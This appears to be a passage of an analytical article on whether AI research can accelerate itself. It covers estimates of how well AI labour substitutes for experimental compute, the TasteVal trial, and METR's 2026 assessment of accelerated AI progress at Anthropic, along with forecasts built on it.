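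Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips in each case. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight γ of two thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, so r would have to exceed 3, far above any of their central estimates. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become so much easier to find that a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

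### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. They had 27 observations, one per company per year: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. If companies choose the cheapest mix of compute K and human labour H, then

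ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between thought and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, companies used far more of it per employee. By this estimate, thought and compute are good substitutes, and limited compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

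Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of large experiments it allows:

E = xK/C

C is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. This version of the model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

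The answers differ because training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49 per cent more compute each year, an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute costs 3.4 times as much each year. The price of compute fell if it is measured in operations, and companies bought more per researcher, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. But the price rose if compute is measured in large experiments, and companies kept paying it, as they would if they had no alternative.

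| Version of the analysis | σ, compute in operations | σ, compute in large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but changing the compute prices moves the first estimate of σ below 1. Even so, with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would let unlimited labour raise research effort about 300-fold.

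A bigger weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. A wrong ratio would bias σ if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, but not if it stayed the same every year, because the error would then only change the constant.

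Neither version clearly fits better. The first relies on better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the first version were right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls their findings inconclusive.

### What small experiments can show

Whether a compute shortage would prevent the acceleration depends on whether useful experiments must use more compute as the largest training runs grow. Companies can already predict a large model's error from much smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It is harder to tell from small models which of two methods will work better at full size.

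Suppose that a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, but that its relative efficiency grows as compute to the power 0.1. It matches the old method at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and is about three times as efficient at 10<sup>26</sup>. A laboratory that tested it only at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP would reject it. A laboratory that also tested it at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP would see its relative efficiency rise by 26 per cent from the smaller test to the larger, and might suspect that it would overtake the old method with more compute. Small experiments can reveal such methods if the trend is regular and the measurements are precise. They will miss a method if its benefit appears only above some larger scale, or if random variation between runs hides it.

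*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop past improvements. According to the paper, confirming an improvement at large scale may often take much more compute than the first trial did, and the estimates leave out failed experiments. But researchers could probably have managed with less compute. If it were scarce, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

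Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed and suggest that more research could produce better ways of extrapolating from small models. Better extrapolation would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's second model. If x is constant, its size doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But if automated researchers raised x as fast as their numbers grew, the supply of useful experiments would keep up with them.

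Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then double, and r again only has to exceed 1, whatever the value of σ. This holds only if the compute needed per experiment falls about as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher. Otherwise, if the two inputs are poor substitutes, the one that grows more slowly limits research progress.

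Chan and colleagues give a reason why this reply might fail. A laboratory would probably use better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same compute, rather than to reproduce the old model with less. If a useful test must take a fixed fraction of the operations in the largest run, the laboratory can run no more such tests than before. The reply therefore holds for research that can be done on smaller or weaker models, but not for research that needs something close to the best model.

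### Training time and tasks that resist automation

Even with enough chips, research takes time. A larger cluster lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A new network design usually requires training a new model from scratch, so the AIs doing the research benefit only after a run that may take three months or more.

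However, developers can partly choose how long to train, and the best length for a training run gets shorter as algorithms improve faster. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as usual, the best length would fall from 8.6 months to about one month. Developers would still have to wait for results within each run.

Cheaper training and repeated post-training of an existing model can also reduce the delay, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can reduce it. If the largest remaining gains come from changes that affect the whole model, post-training will not produce them.

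Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this could produce a short burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by a factor of a hundred reduces the total by just under half. Further improvements to it save little more compute until somebody also improves the other process. A component can also reach a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed.

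Such bursts are most likely where AI can check its work with little compute, for example when it makes trained models run faster. Testing a new network design takes more compute. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how strongly those tasks would limit progress.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of the existing data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each team improves its algorithms. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as teams with large ones, compute would be a weak bottleneck. They also propose testing how reliably improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes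 from better data, since a large share would make an explosion less likely.

The most informative experiments would be expensive, because testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. One commenter on the article doubted this approach and would rather study the barriers to automating real tasks, such as how much data models need and whether they can learn on the job.

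In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* was still calling for companies to run trials that randomly vary both labour and compute. It suggests using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would have trouble distinguishing between values of σ that imply very different amounts of acceleration. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. Few managers could judge that difference, yet a hundredfold increase in labour would double research effort if σ is 0.5 and multiply it by 30 if σ is 2. Trials with AI labour have another advantage, because a company can give a single team a hundred times as much of it.

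*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the closest thing to such a trial so far, comes from outside the large laboratories. It measured how much experimental compute AI models need to match human researchers. It set eight research tasks, such as selecting training data, and gave each participant, a person or an AI model, at most 40 hours on one H100 chip. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer carried out the experiments for everyone, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. Twenty-four experts took part, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

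Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach the same result (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. Leading models' compute advantage over the experts had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much of the budget they used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. The compute models need to match what an expert can achieve with 40 hours of compute has therefore fallen quickly, but their ability to exceed that result has improved more slowly.

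Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking reduces the need for experiments. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, needed less compute when it reasoned for longer. They then made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as its previous best setting, but cost 53 per cent more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency.

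These results are evidence against a σ of zero in small-scale research, where better choices can replace some experiments. They don't show how many experiments better choices can replace, because a σ of 0.5 also allows some replacement. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

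The models also had weaknesses that extra compute alone would not fix. The best human participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the AI models' 540 final submissions contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the human submissions did either. A test of 40 hours on one chip may be too small to reward such inventions.

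Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would keep accelerating on its own for most of the values the paper considers plausible. If people still received a third of the money, progress would not keep accelerating on its own once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Both results assume that an advantage measured on one chip grows just as fast in experiments on thousands of chips.

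### Takeoff speed under each answer

If labour can replace experiments, or if the compute needed for experiments falls as quickly as the compute needed for AI labour, software can improve faster than compute grows. A laboratory could then go through a large part of a takeoff with the chips it already had, and the speed would depend mainly on r and on how much further software can improve.

If neither is true, compute limits research effort, but the limit may be far above today's level. Suppose research effort has been growing 3.2-fold a year, roughly Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI. Automation then raises it 30-fold at once, and it stays there because the laboratory gets no more chips. If we ignore duplicated work and other delays, the first three months would bring as much software progress as two years at the old pace, and the first year as much as three. This burst would not sustain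 itself, and the second year would bring only about seven months' worth, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the limit were twofold, the ceiling for a σ of 0.5, the first year would bring only about one year's worth.

A forecast can assume that compute is scarce and still predict an intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden hold experimental compute constant while AI labour grows, and they still find that more than three years' worth of AI progress would probably happen in one year.

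After such a burst, the supply of new chips would determine how fast software improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experimental compute grew at that rate and r were 1, software would also improve about 3.3-fold a year, close to the usual estimate for recent years. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, software progress would eventually slow to the same rate. More AI researchers could then speed up the takeoff only by helping to make chips and build data centres faster.

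## Is AI progress already accelerating, and is compute the cause?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did over the preceding year and a half, and faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR reached these conclusions after working inside the company for eleven weeks, and published them on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report is the most detailed outside evidence so far on whether AI speeds up AI research, although Anthropic removed much of the supporting data before publication.

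The result surprised many people, including METR's own team. Ideas become harder to find and progress relies on growing compute, so METR thought a marked acceleration would require remarkable growth in some input other than compute. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### What METR saw

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff numbers, code, and spending on AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met them often and helped with the analysis.

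The records covered models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Without data on unreleased models, outsiders can follow the trend only up to the latest public release.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld sensitive information from METR.

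Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but METR relied on his company's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

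METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team disagreed about parts of it. Most staff on the project still came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

### How certain is the doubling?

In the main published estimate, Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its internal capabilities index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's fits in April had put the earlier trend at 13.6 to 15.7 points a year, so the new rate would be about 26 to 30 points a year. The scores rose as much in the past year as they had in the two years before it.

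That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty about how to set up the comparison. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Compared with the old pace, a year would bring less than four months of extra progress at 1.3 and two extra years at 3.

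Anthropic's own published estimates had been below a doubling. According to Zvi, the company estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. A rate of 27 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 14 but 1.4 times an earlier rate of 19. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

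The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Tuning means training for the kinds of questions benchmarks contain, which raises scores more than general ability. If other companies did this heavily in 2024 and 2025, their scores overstate how fast AI was improving then, and Anthropic's trend is the better guide.

Tuning could also have inflated Anthropic's recent scores, but it would produce an acceleration only if Anthropic had tuned its models increasingly hard after October 2025. METR can't fully rule out something similar, because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, which are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure about broader work. However, it also saw signs that the AECI had sometimes understated how much the models'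 real-world effects were growing.

Public scores don't show the same acceleration. In September 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index was still rising at roughly its 2024 pace. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, argues that the acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are counted. If he is right, outsiders cannot check METR's central result until Anthropic releases those models or publishes their scores.

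### Why a compute step does not fit

The jump to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came halfway through the year that METR measured, so it could have steepened the fitted line by itself. Suppose that Anthropic's normal rate is g points a year and that a single compute step adds s points in the middle of a period of w years. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores then has a slope of

g + 1.5 × s/w

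A step in the middle of a period tilts a fitted line 1.5 times as much as a steady rise of the same size would, because it separates the low scores from the high ones. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. A step of that size in the middle of one year would give a slope of 22.3 points a year, or 1.6 times the normal rate. That is inside METR's interval, so the measured ratio cannot rule out a single step.

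The order of the scores is better evidence. If progress jumped once in April and then returned to its old rate, the estimated speed-up should shrink as later models are added. At first it did. In April, *Over eight months of progress in two* used the middle of Anthropic's range of estimates to calculate a threefold speed-up, well above the central estimates from the autumn. But adding the unreleased models from the summer and autumn raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which a single jump in April cannot explain.

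A series of steps in compute could explain the acceleration, but only if compute's average growth rate had risen sharply. At the usual rates, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which together add 1.18 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Progress 1.9 times as fast would require another 1.06 orders of magnitude a year. If compute supplied all of the increase, Anthropic's training compute would have had to grow about 57-fold in a year (10<sup>0.70 + 1.06</sup>).

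METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had figures for training compute in many areas, including reinforcement learning, where a change of that size would be hard to miss. Compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration indirectly either, through algorithms that work better at larger scale. Under the relation that Gundlach and colleagues found, the gains from those algorithms grow at the same rate as before if compute does.

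Compute growth still contributes to progress. On the same industry-wide figures, it used to supply about 59 per cent of annual growth in effective compute and would now supply about 31 per cent, because software now contributes so much more. If compute stopped growing, progress would slow even at a laboratory where AI did much of the research.

More compute may also have caused part of the acceleration indirectly. METR's conclusion concerns the compute used to train models, but AI systems also need chips to do research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. With far fewer chips, Anthropic would presumably have gained less from the same models.

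Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, offered another explanation in May, six months before METR's report. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* attributed much of the recent advance to tools such as code interpreters and to the programs that run and check a model's work. Better tools count as algorithmic progress in the broad sense, so his explanation is compatible with METR's finding on compute. It leaves open whether people or AI systems developed the tools.

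### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it roughly 1.7 times as fast (80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

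People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is consistent with this. It rates AI's role in each kind of research work from AL0 (not involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

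Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It had at least a collaborative role in more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries a risk.

Davidson's formulas roughly suggest that if AI fully automated 26 per cent of the research and people concentrated on the rest, research output would rise by a factor of between 1.35 and 2.5, depending on how many copies of the AI the company ran. At the lower figure, this automation alone would not double the overall pace. Much of the gain would then have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, as Anthropic's staff told METR. But the estimate could be too high or too low, because the index measures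 how much work AI leads, not how important that work is.

### What can self-reports show?

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because employees put little effort into the informal Slack polls and because the company as a whole does not speed up as much as its individual employees.

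An employee who thinks only about the tasks that AI does best might honestly report working 12 times as fast. Suppose someone spends a third of the day writing code and now does it 12 times as fast. The same day's work then takes about 69 per cent of a day, so the overall speedup is only 1.4 times.

METR (2026) had already criticised such evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

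Code output can be measured without relying on people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

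A simple example shows how the inference can work. Let a researcher's output depend on code and on all other work, with code given a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by

8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2

If half of the code now merged is padding, the useful amount has risen only fourfold and output has risen 1.6-fold. If code is given a weight of one half, the original eightfold rise would multiply output by 2.8. The result depends on the quality of the code and its importance to the research, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

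### From company-wide progress back to the researcher

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to infer, in several steps, how much more productive the researchers must have become. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

Researchers improve the software, while growth in compute continues as before. If software normally supplies a share s of progress and total progress becomes a times as fast, software must improve

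m = 1 + (a − 1)/s

times as fast. For a doubling, m is 2.5 if software's share is two thirds and 3 if it is one half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. At the usual growth rates, software's share is only 0.41 and m is about 3.5.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. Making software progress two to three times as fast with the same compute then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

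She compares a tenfold gain to each researcher having ten days to work for every day that passes outside, rather than having a team of ten. She notes that ten is close to the 12 that staff reported.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's method magnifies any error in the starting figure. If software's share is one half, the labour gain before her final adjustment is 2.6 times when progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 25 times when progress is three times as fast. METR considers both starting figures possible, so a reported gain of 5 or 20 times would have fitted almost as well.

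Her calculation is more informative about whether a shortage of experiments limits research. If AI labour and experimental compute were poor substitutes, with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. But doubling overall progress requires software to improve at least 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, either labour must replace experiments more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI must have found ways to learn more from each unit of compute. An acceleration of 1.3 times would not support this conclusion, because it would require only a 1.6-fold software speed-up, which is possible with a σ of 0.5.

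METR looked directly for limits on AI progress and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold it back over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

### Anthropic's own threshold

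Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

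Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had warned investors, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Her view is reasonable if the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, contains Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. If the company's progress was unusually slow then, as METR thinks possible, doubling that rate may not be enough to meet the threshold. The estimate that includes all developers, 1.4 times, would also fall short.

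METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raises the same question about earlier models. It agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

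In his 5 November statement, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its policy. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

### Can faster research sustain itself?

Naam (2026) makes the most detailed sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

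Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive gains on AI measures bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the same pace takes exponentially more resources, so laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He thinks OpenAI's data show how weak the feedback from better AI to further progress is. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that his case needs better data.

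The strength of a simple feedback loop is the ratio of each gain to the one before it. At a strength of one fifth, an initial improvement of 100 units leads to another 20, then 4, then 0.8, and so on, for a total of 125. At one tenth, the total is about 111. At these strengths, AI speeds up progress somewhat, but the gains die away unless something else keeps adding to them. At a strength of one, each gain produces another of the same size, so the process sustains itself.

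METR's assessment counts against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, at least at Anthropic, whose unreleased models' scores he did not have. The assessment does not refute his claim about the strength of the feedback loop, because people and growing compute also improve AI. Together, these could make AI useful enough to double the pace of research, even if the extra research from AI would not be enough to produce the next improvement of the same size.

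Jaffe and Sherburn projected self-sustaining progress mainly for the case where AI directs every experiment, but Anthropic's researchers were still directing most of the work in 2026.

### What forecasters assume about the next year

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi estimates something similar for fully automated self-improvement, and says the measured speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. These forecasts assume that the pace will keep rising. METR measured a faster average over one year, so the pace could also stay at twice its old level or fall back.

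One way to make the acceleration compound is to assume that every two years' worth of progress at the old rate doubles the pace again. If A is the progress after October 2026, in years at the old rate, then

dA/dt = 2 × 2<sup>A/2</sup>

After six months, this formula gives 1.2 years' worth of progress, compared with 1.0 if the pace stays doubled. After a year, it gives 3.4 instead of 2. Five months later it reaches infinity, so by then it no longer describes anything real. The first six months of scores would hardly be enough to tell the two paths apart, since METR's present estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8.

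The pace would compound only if AI's help grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. In the usual model, software efficiency rises as total research effort to the power r. Suppose that software normally improves threefold a year and that AI has made it improve m times as fast. With equal weights for labour and experimental compute, and ignoring duplicated work, the productivity gain from AI must keep multiplying each year by

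3<sup>2(m − 1)/r</sup>

just to hold software at that pace. At m = 2.5, Cotra's lower figure for a doubling of overall progress, the requirement depends heavily on r.

| r | Yearly growth in AI's productivity gain needed to hold the pace | Pace if the gain grows 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27× | falls |
| 1.2 | 16× | roughly steady |
| 1.5 | 9× | rises |
| 1.9 | 5.7× | rises |

The last column uses polls of Anthropic's employees, who put their gain at about two times in February and 12 times in October. That sixfold rise in eight months is equivalent to about 15-fold a year. The polls are too weak to establish that rate, and they may not have asked the same question each time. Even accurate answers would not settle the forecast, because the boundary in the table is at an r of about 1.2, in the middle of the published central estimates of 0.83 to 1.89.

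Cotra and Naam can therefore accept the same measured acceleration and still expect different futures. Cotra's naive forecast requires each improvement in AI to add more research than rising difficulty takes away. Naam thinks rising difficulty takes away far more than each improvement adds. METR considers faster acceleration a significant risk because it found neither strong diminishing returns nor clear bottlenecks, and some growth rates had recently risen again.

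Projecting the share of research that AI leads also requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, used Anthropic's index to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The index has two published values, less than 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through them reaches 90 per cent in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which steepens in the middle, reaches it by about February 2027. Neither curve allows for a last group of tasks that AI cannot do.

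OpenAI has set a later date, March 2028, for a comparable goal. According to The Indian Express, it aims by then to have built an AI researcher that can advance the field, and it says it is making strong progress. A company's target is weak evidence about when such a system will exist, but it shows that OpenAI was not planning on the fastest of these extrapolations.

AECI scores over the next year could distinguish between the forecasts better than more polls. If employees report ever larger gains while the AECI keeps rising at its current rate, either the reports are inflated or harder problems are absorbing the extra work. If the AECI starts rising faster again without faster growth in compute, the case for compounding becomes much stronger.
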